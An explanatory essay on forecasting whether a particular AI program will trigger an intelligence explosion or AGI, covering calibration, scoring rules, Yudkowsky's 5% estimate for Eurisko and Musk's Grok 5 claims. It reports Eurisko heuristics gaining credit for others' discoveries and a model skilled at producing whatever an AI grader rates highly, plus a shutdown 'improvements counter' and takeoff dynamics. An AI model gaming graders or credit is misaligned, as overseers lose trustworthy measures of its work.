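# Estimating the chance that a given AI program starts a singularity, and how well such personal estimates hold up

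## What such a claim says and how a probability is judged

Wired's *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave a 5 percent chance that the Singularity was about to happen when another researcher started a program he hoped would be AI-like. In an October 2025 post, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, put the probability that his company's unfinished model Grok 5 would achieve artificial general intelligence at "10% and rising" (IBTimes UK, *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large*).

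Both are program-specific claims, meaning that each gives a probability for one particular program. The event in each claim has never happened, so neither man could base his number on records of past cases, as an insurer can for house fires. Each number is a credence, a person's own probability for a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Two people can hold different credences about the same program without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they may know different things about it.

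Personal probabilities can still be checked against outcomes through calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a person is well calibrated, about 5% of the claims to which they give a 5% probability come true. Calibration applies only to a collection of forecasts, because a single forecast of 5% is compatible with the event either happening or not happening.

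### What the program would have to do

Here, artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Other writers require virtually all such work, and AI could reach the two thresholds years apart. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. People often treat AGI and transformative AI as one event, but *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), allows that AGI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. The report also describes how sweeping change could come without further breakthroughs in what the best systems can do. If the cost of computing a fixed task falls fourfold each year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million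 in six years, and cognitive work that only a few organisations can now afford will become a commodity.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Recent definitions add a measure of speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter test for an explosion driven by software: AI progress would have to accelerate even with no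 growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers.

A program can improve itself without starting a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts three outcomes as "recursive self-improvement": the intelligence of successive systems may explode, progress may only speed up by some multiple, or the gains may quickly fizzle out. Chan and colleagues distinguish these outcomes using r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. It compares the growth of the automated workforce with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Progress fades over time if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with wide uncertainty. In September 2026 they judged that the productivity gains from automation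 had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it.

The singularity is the vaguest of these terms. It means a change driven by machines smarter than people, so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who popularised the word, described a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". McCullagh noted that even believers in the Singularity admitted the term had no precise meaning. It does have one in mathematics, where a quantity grows to infinity in a finite time. If a quantity doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. Genewein and colleagues point out that only this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, leads to a singularity in the strict sense, while common usage covers any very rapid takeoff. They add that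 in real, finite systems frictions usually slow growth long before it could become infinite. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process, and a singularity as the hypothesised end state.

Musk's 10% is for AGI and Yudkowsky's 5% is for a singularity, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show whose claim is bolder. Someone who gave Grok 5 a 10% chance of reaching AGI, and gave that AGI a 20% chance of setting off an intelligence explosion, would give Grok 5 only a 2% chance of setting one off that way.

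### Soon, this one, and too large to ignore

Discussions of this subject often combine three claims: that AI will arrive soon, that a particular program will start a singularity, and that the chance of it doing so is too large to ignore. Evidence for one of these claims may only weakly support the others.

The claim that AI will arrive soon is about the whole field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast comes true whichever laboratory builds the system. The paper also cites a survey from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record at forecasting) gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted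 for improvements in software, would triple by 2029. The two estimates differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they forecast different events, since a system could build its successor without tripling that growth rate.

A program-specific claim has to share out whatever probability the general claim supplies. Suppose a person is 90% sure that somebody will build AGI within three years, and sees ten programs with equal chances of getting there first. Each program then gets 9%. Near-certainty about AI is therefore compatible with a low number for any one system, and Musk's own statements fit this pattern. In June 2026 he said that AI "unequivocally smarter than humans in every way" was probably no more than a year or two away, according to NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways*. That says nothing about whose AI it would be. In September, when a user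 on the platform X asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he answered that it would be Grok 5, as reported in IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). The sharing-out also puts a ceiling on a group of forecasters. If eleven developers each gave their own program a 10% chance of being first, the total would be 110%, and at least one of them would have to be too high. (The ceiling applies only to being first. Several programs can all reach AGI in the end.)

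A small daily chance of a singularity adds up to a large one within a few years. Yudkowsky told McCullagh that he "wouldn't be surprised if tomorrow was the Final Dawn", the last sunrise before machines remade the Earth and the Sun, but he gave no probability. Suppose someone gives a 0.1% chance to a singularity tomorrow, and would say the same on every later morning if nothing had happened by then. The chance of getting through a year without one is 0.999 multiplied by itself 365 times, or about 0.69. That implies a 31% chance of a singularity within a year, 67% within three years and 97% within ten. At 1% a day, the chance is already 97% within one year. Conversely, a 90% chance over ten years corresponds to a constant daily chance of only about 0.06%. By that standard, 5% for one program on the day it starts up is very high, about eighty times the daily chance given by someone who already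 thinks a singularity is very likely within the decade.

The same calculation applies to AI programs. If a comparable program starts up every month and each has a 5% chance of starting a singularity, the chance that at least one does so is 46% within a year and 95% within five years. Anyone who gives 5% to a single program should therefore also say how many similar programs they expect.

A forecaster can reasonably resist the conclusion in two ways. One is to hold that the program is unlike any other likely to be built, so the 5% applies only to it. The other is to hold that all such programs depend on the same unknown fact, so each failure should lower the estimate for the next. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that programs of this kind can explode at all, and if they can, the first one will. Sixty such programs then have the same total chance as one, 5%. The total can range from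 5% to 95% depending entirely on how the forecaster thinks the cases are connected, so an estimate of 5% for one program is incomplete without that information.

The claim that a chance is too large to ignore is a claim about what to do. In the simplest version, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C divided by L. If the loss is ten thousand times the cost, any probability above 0.01% is enough, so a person who estimates 5% and a person who estimates 0.2% should both take the precaution. Chan and colleagues reason similarly when they write that "the high stakes warrant serious further attention" despite great uncertainty. Yudkowsky made a related argument in a 2001 email printed in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001). He explained that he was acting because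 his actions led to the greatest probability of success available, not necessarily because he forecast a large one.

Arguments of this kind correctly show that high stakes lower the probability at which action makes sense, but they supply no evidence about how large the probability is for a given program. The economist Robin Hanson pressed this point in his debate with Yudkowsky over sudden takeoffs. He imagined a company, UberTool, whose plan, if it worked, would let it suddenly dominate most industries. With gains that large, he wrote, even a very tiny probability of success might tempt an investor, but he asked what it would take to convince the investor that UberTool had even that chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need to be doing something on the order of the invention of animal or human brains.

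### Scoring the number afterwards

A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, in the form known as log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and zero is perfect.

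For example, two people might look at the same program before it starts, and one might put the chance of a singularity at 5% and the other at 0.2%. Their losses for each possible outcome are as follows.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Log loss, no event | Brier, event | Log loss, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 0.2% | 0.000004 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 6.2 |

If the event does not happen, the person who said 0.2% scores better on both rules. The two Brier scores are only 0.0025 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and both are very good, so the 625 to 1 ratio between them is misleading.

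The outcome provides little evidence about which forecast was better. This can be measured with the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence was under each view. The person at 0.2% had given a 99.8% chance to no singularity and the person at 5% had given it 95%, so the outcome was 1.05 times as probable under the lower forecast. An observer who started with no preference between the two should now lean towards 0.2%, with about 51% confidence.

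Had the event happened, the log losses would have been 3.0 and 6.2. The likelihood ratio would have been 25 in favour of the person who said 5%, enough to move the same observer from 50% to about 96%. The Brier scores would have differed much less, at 0.90 and 0.996, because the Brier score caps the penalty for any single forecast at 1. Log loss has no cap, so someone who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite loss. This makes log loss the more revealing rule for rare and dramatic events.

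Both rules are worth using because forecasters minimise their expected loss by stating their honest credence. Suppose someone privately believes 5% but considers announcing 0% to look cautious. By their own estimate, the expected Brier loss is 0.0475 if they say 5% and 0.05 if they say 0%. Exaggerating the number to attract attention also raises the expected loss. These penalties are small for a single forecast, however, and a forecaster who cares more about publicity than about a score can easily accept them.

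If one program fails to start a singularity, that is only slight evidence for an estimate of 0.2% over one of 5%, so it is a poor reason to reject the 5%. Pointing out that 5% is low is also a poor defence of it, since any low number could be defended the same way. A long run of failures would be much stronger evidence. With a single case, we have to judge the estimate by the reasoning behind it and by the forecaster's other predictions.

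The reasoning behind a probability can be checked before the outcome is known. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen does this by asking what an extreme value would commit a person to. He would have a hard time taking seriously anyone who gave 99% to the creation of artificial intelligence within a century, because that leaves almost no room for unknown engineering obstacles or for the few percent chance that civilisation suffers a major setback. A probability for a specific program can be checked in the same way. To start an explosion, the program must be able to improve itself, the gains must lead to further gains instead of dying out, and this must happen with this version and on this hardware. A person might reach 5% by giving those steps 50%, 20% and 50%, each conditional on the ones before. A critic who knows the program can then say which of the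 three is too high. Yudkowsky asked for this sort of scrutiny in his 2001 email, after a well-known researcher had dismissed his essay as worthless speculation. He wrote that a hostile reaction from a distinguished scientist neither proves nor disproves a controversial theory, and that the reader has to look at the content.

A forecaster's other predictions help in judging such a claim because many of them can be checked sooner and concern less rare events. In August 2025 Musk wrote that Grok 5 would be out before the end of that year, and IBTimes UK noted that the deadline passed without a launch. He gave no probability, but if he had said 90%, his Brier loss on that forecast would have been 0.81, more than three hundred times the loss for someone who gives a 5% chance to a singularity that doesn't happen. Predicting a release date is a different task from predicting AGI, and one miss is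 weak evidence about a forecaster, but a few dozen such forecasts can reveal overconfidence long before the singularity claim can be checked.

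## The five percent estimate for Eurisko

The program behind Yudkowsky's 5% was very probably Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. McCullagh named neither the program nor the researcher, and he paraphrased Yudkowsky's estimate. His sentence reads as if Yudkowsky formed the belief while the program was starting up. Yudkowsky could not have done that with Eurisko, because he was 21 in April 2001 and so was a toddler when Lenat first ran it. The 5% would then be his judgment, made twenty years later and knowing that no singularity had happened, of the probability an informed observer should have given in the early 1980s.

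The best evidence that the program was Eurisko comes from the treatise that prompted the Wired article. Its June 2001 edition, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), describes Lenat as taking "a real (albeit tiny) risk" of a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast rise to superhuman intelligence, when he first switched Eurisko on. The scene matches McCullagh's, but "tiny" is an odd word for a five percent chance. McCullagh may have got a spoken number slightly wrong, or Yudkowsky may have used "tiny" loosely.

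Yudkowsky's emailed reply to the article doesn't settle whether it reported the 5% correctly. In the excerpts that McCullagh and Yudkowsky made public, he complained that the article dwelt on his life story and reworded one of his own quotations, but he didn't mention the 5%. Since he fixed a quotation, he would probably also have objected to a badly wrong number. However, McCullagh shortened the exchange before forwarding it and may have cut an objection.

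People who argued over the Wired sentence in October 2014 also took the program to be Eurisko. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter thom remembered a much younger Yudkowsky cautioning that Lenat should have seen a "non-zero chance" of a hard takeoff. That memory supports the story but not the 5% figure, since 0.001% is also a non-zero chance. The figure rests on one journalist's paraphrase. Even if the paraphrase is accurate, the figure may not reflect Yudkowsky's later views, because he has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

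### How Eurisko worked

Before Eurisko, Lenat had written AM, the Automated Mathematician, a program that explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Unlike AM, Eurisko let heuristics work on one another. Yudkowsky summarised the idea in a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), saying that heuristics that apply to any domain also apply to heuristics themselves, and so can improve themselves.

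Eurisko can apply the rule "if something usually fails but occasionally pays off, try a narrower version of it" to a mathematical concept to get a more specialised concept. It can also apply the rule to another rule, try out the more specialised rule that results, and keep it if the results are good. The original rule also usually fails and occasionally pays off, so Eurisko can narrow that one too.

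All this depended on the program's record of which rules had been useful, and that record could be wrong. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that some heuristics had ended up getting credit for other heuristics' findings. Such a rule scores well without discovering anything, and a program that relies on the scores will keep it.

Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players designed fleets of starships within a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat, an outsider to the game, entered fleets he had designed with Eurisko's help and won two years in a row, the second time under changed rules. He attributed about 60% of the design to himself and 40% to the program.

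Some participants in the 2009 discussion doubted even that share. One suggested that Eurisko might have served mainly as a simulator, with Lenat judging the designs it tested. Another suspected that Eurisko was a "mechanical Turk", named after the chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. Others replied that Traveller attracted obsessive players, and that an outsider was unlikely to beat them twice if his program did nothing. That is a fair argument against outright fakery, but an ordinary simulator might have given Lenat enough of an advantage if the other players had no computer.

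The 5% estimate depends on how much of Eurisko's success came from Lenat himself. One participant who had read Lenat's papers remembered that AM found many interesting facts about mathematics, but that Lenat decided which were important. A hard takeoff requires a program that can recognise its own improvements. If Eurisko also needed Lenat to pick out its good ideas, it could improve itself only as fast as he could read its output.

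For decades, outsiders had little chance of checking any of this because Lenat did not release the source code. A programmer who went through his papers in 2009 could not work out what the program's main loop looked like. The code has since turned up, and people can run it with Medley Interlisp, an implementation of the programming environment of Eurisko's era.

The same discussion contains a plausible account of why Eurisko stalled. It performed poorly until Lenat realised that its vocabulary had to be close to the subject it was exploring. With a suitable vocabulary, interesting statements are short, and a program that tries many short statements will find them by chance. AM had this advantage from the start, because its programming language, Lisp, is closely related to mathematics. For a new subject, somebody had to find the right vocabulary first, which may have been the hardest part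 of the work.

Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering a vast number of facts. Robin Hanson, arguing with Yudkowsky in 1998, said Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that researchers had already found most of the big insights, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that Lenat had won with one big insight and then failed with many small ones. If Lenat was right, a program like Eurisko had little chance of a sudden takeoff, because it would have needed years of collected knowledge before each advance.

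### The case for 5%

Yudkowsky's argument starts from how little anyone knew at the time. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he described Eurisko as the first system of its kind and pointed out that nobody had yet shown classical AI to be a dead end.

He had already argued in his 1998 message that ordinary technology was a poor guide to self-improving programs. Evolution improved human brains, but the brains did not then improve evolution. In a self-improving program, the program being improved also does the improving. He wrote this as y′ = P(y), where y is the program's ability and y′ is its rate of progress. Ability can shoot upwards or level off, depending on the shape of P. In the same message he said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow the equation. He used the equation only to show the flaws in other people's analogies, so it doesn't support any particular probability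 for Eurisko.

He also believed that an AI that reaches a certain threshold goes on to superintelligence in relatively short order (*Re: making microsingularities*, Yudkowsky, 2001). According to *Creating Friendly AI*, that threshold depends on how much computing power the system has and how well it can rewrite its own source code. In the early 1980s nobody knew how much of either was necessary. Someone who believes in such a threshold but doesn't know where it lies has some reason to worry about every new program that might be above it.

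A defender of the 5% estimate made the same point in 2014 with an analogy to critical mass, the amount of material needed for a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose you know how an atomic bomb works but not how much uranium it takes, and someone proposes to smash together two fist-sized lumps of uranium-238. You might give a 50% chance of a massive explosion and a 10% chance that an explosion would take ten times as much uranium. If it does take ten times as much, the lumps were far from exploding, but your 50% was still reasonable given what you knew.

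Someone soon pointed out that the physics in this example is wrong. No amount of uranium-238 will explode when you bang it together, because it can't sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 can, but a bomb has to bring the critical mass together very fast. Pushing the pieces together by hand gives only a moderately large explosion and a lethal dose of radiation, because the reaction blows them apart too early.

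Someone who doesn't know one isotope from the other may still reasonably say 50%, so the correction doesn't refute the defender. But it improves the analogy by adding a possibility that the original left out. Eurisko might have been like too little uranium-235, below a threshold that a larger version would have crossed. It might also have been like uranium-238, a kind of program that would not start a singularity at any size. Anyone estimating the chance in 1981 needed to allow for both, and the second should have lowered the estimate.

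Ignorance about the threshold is a good argument against giving 0%, but it doesn't justify 5% over other small probabilities. Yudkowsky compared Eurisko with the worry, during the Manhattan Project, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He wrote that the probability was "allegedly" set at three in one million before the first test. An estimate of 5% is about 17,000 times higher. The physicists could calculate how energy spreads through air, but nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence, so a person could have defended 0.1% for Eurisko about as well as 5%.

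### What people could have known at the time

Critics of the 5% estimate argue mainly that Eurisko's computers were very weak, that it could modify itself only in limited ways, and that later programs with far more resources did not start a singularity either. All three arguments may partly reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in experiments published in 1975. Participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%. In another experiment, he asked people who had been told a result to answer as they would have without knowing it, but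 they still gave too much probability to the outcome they had heard.

The critics' strongest argument is that the computers were too weak, and it also depends least on hindsight. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued as early as 1976 that computers of the time had far too little power to match human intelligence, so Lenat could have taken this into account. However, Moravec was comparing computers with brains, and nobody could rule out that a well-designed program would need much less power than a brain. A careful observer in 1981 would have lowered the estimate because of the weak hardware, but not to zero.

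Lenat could have known only part of the argument about limited self-modification before he ran Eurisko. He had written the program, so he knew which parts of itself it could change, but he discovered how much it depended on a suitable vocabulary only by using it. In the 2009 discussion, a sceptic posting as rwallace argued that Eurisko's improvements to itself were fairly trivial, and that its important discoveries were about Traveller, a formal puzzle whose rules Lenat had coded into the program. That argument is a good reason for a low estimate today, but it relies on results that did not exist when Lenat first ran the program.

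The failure of later programs is the argument most vulnerable to hindsight bias. Cyc had decades of work and much better computers. In *Re: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, from July 2001, Yudkowsky thought it might understand "before" or "cause", but not "ball" or "red". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, describes Eurisko as a self-improving AI in a limited domain that could not reach human-level general intelligence. None of this was available in 1981. Cyc is also a weak test of Eurisko's central idea, heuristics that change heuristics, because it relied on stored facts instead. Participants in the 2009 discussion found almost no follow-up to Eurisko itself.

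How far a program falls short of a takeoff can be evidence about an estimate, depending on what the forecaster expected. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance of a takeoff, 5% of a near miss and 90% of nothing remotely close, and a critic gives 0.2%, 0.2% and 99.6%. If nothing remotely close happens, that outcome was only 1.1 times as probable under the critic's forecast. If the first person had instead given 45% to a near miss and 50% to nothing close, the outcome would have been twice as probable under the critic's forecast, which is stronger evidence against the first person. Eurisko's complete failure to take off therefore counts heavily only against someone who expected it to come close. There is no sign that Yudkowsky did. In a reply in the 2009 discussion, he described Eurisko as a first step along a dangerous path and added that he was not saying Eurisko in particular had gone far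 enough.

Hindsight bias also complicates the defence of the 5%. Yudkowsky knew that Eurisko had failed, which should have pushed his estimate down. If the bias affected him as it affected Fischhoff's participants, he would have given a higher number in 1981. He also believed in 2001 that the Singularity might come at any time, which would have pushed his estimate up. We can't tell from a single number how much each of these influenced him.

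I think a reasonable estimate for 1981 is well below 5%, mainly because the hardware was weak and Lenat could inspect the program before he ran it.

 That judgment depends on facts available at the time, but it comes from someone who knows the outcome, so it deserves some suspicion too.

### The 2014 counter-forecast

One critic in the 2014 argument tried to avoid the charge of hindsight by making a forecast. The critic, who claimed a deep knowledge of computer science and AI research, gave at most a 0.2% chance that anyone in the world would develop strong AI (roughly, AI with general human-level ability) or a program capable of a hard takeoff within the next two years. That was 25 times lower than the 5% estimate for starting Eurisko once. The critic argued that one program in the early 1980s could hardly have had a higher chance than the whole field in 2014.

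The two years passed without strong AI or a takeoff, so the forecast succeeded. But one success is very weak evidence for 0.2% over 5%. A forecaster would need about 1,500 independent successes in a row to show from results alone, with 95% confidence, that such forecasts fail less than 0.2% of the time.

The success is even weaker evidence about Eurisko, because by 2014 researchers had three more decades of experience, including many failures, and could reasonably be more confident than Lenat's contemporaries that strong AI was a long way off. The critic's opponents also doubted the 0.2% estimate. The critic had said the figure allowed for overconfidence, but they replied that keeping a bias in mind does little to correct it. People learn what 95% confidence feels like by making many predictions and seeing which ones fail.

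### What 5% would have justified

Whether Lenat should have taken precautions is a separate question from whether 5% was accurate. A participant in the 2009 discussion suggested one chance in 10,000 as a reasonable threshold for concern about a risk to human survival, in the sense of asking, "hey, is anyone looking into this?" Lenat's 5% is 500 times that threshold, and even 0.2% is 20 times the threshold.

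*Creating Friendly AI* proposed an "improvements counter" as a precaution for programs like Eurisko. It would count each new heuristic, adjusted parameter or discovery as an improvement. If a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter alerts the programmers, saves the program's state and shuts it down. The program has to check the counter after every improvement, because a great deal could happen in an hour. Yudkowsky admitted that counting would miss a takeoff consisting of a few very good improvements, and that almost any alert would be a false alarm. But the counter would take almost no effort to add, so even a very small risk would justify it.

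About 4.5 billion people were alive in 1981, so a 5% chance of killing all of them amounts to 225 million expected deaths. Nobody who believed the risk was 5% should have switched Eurisko on with only a counter for protection. Yudkowsky's modest proposal therefore fits the "tiny" risk in his treatise much better than the 5% in Wired. The two estimates could still be consistent if most of the 5% was the chance of a good outcome, but the treatise gives little support for that reading, since Yudkowsky writes there that nothing in Eurisko's design would have made it friendly.

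The estimate for Eurisko had much less bearing on Yudkowsky's own education. McCullagh reported that Yudkowsky had skipped high school and college because he thought dangerous AI might arrive as early as tomorrow. Eurisko was in the past by then, so his decision depended on the chance of a singularity in the years ahead. Suppose college takes four years and pays off over the following forty. A single 5% chance that a singularity wipes out the benefit reduces those forty years to an expected 38, which would hardly change anyone's plans. A 5% chance every year reduces them to about 13, which makes college much less attractive. He needed a high, recurring probability to justify skipping college on these grounds.

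Yudkowsky had another reason that depended less on dates. He wrote in an autobiographical essay that his efforts could make the difference between life and death for most of humanity. If that were true, even a small chance of success would outweigh an ordinary career. Such reasoning can run into a problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people unless he gets it. Anyone who decides by multiplying probabilities by stakes will have to pay, because however improbable they think the threat is, the stranger can name enough victims to make the expected loss exceed five dollars.

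The argument about Eurisko was not a mugging at 5% or even 0.2%, because people take ordinary precautions against dangers of that size and evidence about the program could move the estimate in either direction. A very small probability does not by itself make an argument a mugging. Three in one million is far below the threshold of one in 10,000, but the Manhattan Project physicists could investigate the danger with a calculation that could show it was not real.

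The 2009 discussion came closer to a mugging when rwallace claimed that fear of AI could itself doom humanity by discouraging research that people would need to survive. With extinction at stake on both sides, the choice depends on which danger is more probable. An opponent broke rwallace's scenario into six steps, gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.05, and multiplied them to get about one in 50,000, which is below the threshold for concern. But the 0.01, for the chance that fear of AI would put off the crucial researchers, was a guess. Changing it to 0.05 raises the result to about one in 10,000, right at the threshold, and nobody in the discussion had evidence for choosing one figure over the other.

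## Stating the claim so that it can be settled

The Wired sentence about Yudkowsky's 5% didn't name a program, give a deadline or define a singularity, which is partly why people were still arguing about it in 2014. Forecasters avoid such arguments by writing resolution criteria, the conditions under which a forecast counts as right or wrong, before they know the outcome.

The criteria for settling a claim about one AI program have to identify the program and its version, describe the event it is supposed to bring about, and include a test for whether that event has happened. They also need a deadline, a named person or group to decide unclear cases, and a rule for what happens if the program is never released. Election forecasts can usually do without that last rule because the election will take place anyway, whereas an AI company can delay a release indefinitely.

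### Musk's claims about Grok 5

On 17 September 2025 Musk wrote that xAI now had "a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5, and that he had never thought so before (TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025)). No outcome could have proved him wrong, because "a chance" could mean 1% or 90%. His "10% and rising" a month later was better, because a scoring rule can grade a 10% estimate. "And rising" adds little, because if he was confident that he would be saying 20% in a month, he should have said about 20% already.

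Musk's posts also come close to defining AGI as a system that can do "anything a human with a computer can do" but is not smarter than all humans and computers combined. He was more likely explaining the term than making a promise about Grok 5, as IBTimes UK reported, because a promise would not fit with a 10% chance. He added that "that" was probably three to five years away, presumably meaning a machine smarter than everyone combined, since the same timeline for AGI would contradict his hopes for Grok 5.

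The launch date has moved several times. Musk first promised Grok 5 by the end of 2025. In November 2025 he told an investment conference that the model was in training and that its release was planned for the first quarter of 2026. That quarter also passed without a release, as the Swedish news service Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* noted in June. According to CometAPI (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, he said in August 2026 that he intended to release it before the end of the year. On 10 November neither Grok 5 nor its predecessor Grok 4.8 was out, and Musk said Grok 5 should overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", which points to January or February 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). Each of the four times, the promised launch was less than five months away.

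His expectations of the model have changed too. He once told investors that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin on every measure. In September 2026 he told users of X that it might surpass everything then available, IT之家 reported, and he still named it as the model that would be AGI. By November he was comparing it with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Beating one existing model is a much smaller claim than reaching AGI, but much easier to check.

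More than a year after Musk gave his 10%, nobody can say whether Grok 5 achieved AGI. During 2026 xAI rewrote much of its training software and used it on Grok 4.8, so the model eventually named Grok 5 may have little in common with the one in training in November 2025. A later model also benefits from another year of research across the field. A 10% chance for a model launched in early 2026 is therefore a different claim from a 10% chance for one launched in 2027. xAI also chooses the names, so it could keep releasing versions of Grok 4 until it has a model good enough to call Grok 5.

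The table shows one way to rewrite the October 2025 claim so that someone could score it.

| Part | What Musk said | A version that could be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Grok 5 | The first model xAI offers to the public as Grok 5, with the tools xAI supplies |
| Event | AGI: anything a human with a computer can do | It does computer-based work as well as professionals do |
| Test | None | It completes at least as many of 300 randomly chosen work tasks as professionals hired to do the same tasks, and at least half of those in every occupation |
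| Deadline | None for AGI; launch promised for early 2026 | 30 June 2026, three months after the end of the promised launch quarter |
| Who decides | Nobody | Three judges named in advance, with no financial ties to AI companies, who don't know which work came from the model |
| No release | Not mentioned | Counts as no |

No test can cover "anything", so this one uses a sample of tasks. If the model and the professionals each complete about 90% of them, luck alone could easily put their scores up to five points apart, so a close result would be hard to interpret. The test also sets a minimum for each occupation, because a model could have an excellent average and still be useless at, say, bookkeeping, and Musk's definition allows no such gaps.

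The meaning of the 10% depends on how the forecast is scored if the model isn't released by the deadline. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a launch by then, and a 10% chance of AGI if the launch happens, gives only a 5% chance to the claim in the table, which requires both. If Musk meant a 10% chance given that Grok 5 came out, the fair rule is to cancel the forecast if it doesn't. But he controls the launch, so under that rule he could avoid a bad score by waiting. Under the rule in the table, the claim would have failed in June 2026 with a Brier score of 0.01, which is close to perfect, so stating the claim precisely would barely have hurt his score.

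### Disputes over whether a threshold was met

People can dispute the result of even a published test with a numerical score. In Anthropic's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI models, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. But IBTimes UK pointed out that Opus 5.5 ran at the "xhigh" effort setting and Astra at "high". This setting controls how much reasoning a model does on a task, so the scores don't show which model is better under equal conditions.

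Musk's prediction that Grok 5 will overtake Opus 5.5 could run into the same difficulty. If Grok 5 scores higher than Opus 5.5 at one setting and lower at another, Musk and his critics can both claim to be right.

Models being compared should have the same settings and tools, but a claim about what a product can do should cover the tools that come with it. Musk's definition refers to a human with a computer, so it seems fair to let Grok 5 use its own tools too, as in the table above. This choice has to be made before the test, because afterwards everyone will know which option favors their side.

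People also disagree about which abilities a test of AGI should cover. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus measured current AI against ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count it could do no more than two. A list of tasks is far easier to check than a general impression, but Marcus did the counting himself. He also chose the tasks for an AI as good as the best human, a higher bar than Musk's, so Grok 5 could satisfy Musk's definition and fail Marcus's.

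Handing the decision to experts does not remove the problem. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, was to be decided by agreement among "industry experts". One user wanted to bet but refused those terms because they thought such experts were biased. Letting an AI system grade the work would be worse. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of a later version of Astra, Zvi found the model very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. He also found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Human judges scoring ordinary work tasks would be more likely to notice that weakness.

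### Two sets of criteria on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI with detailed criteria. The easier one asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. It requires a single system that can do four things a typical college-educated person would find easy:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell the system from a person by conversation;
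- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that a reader can only interpret correctly with everyday knowledge;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

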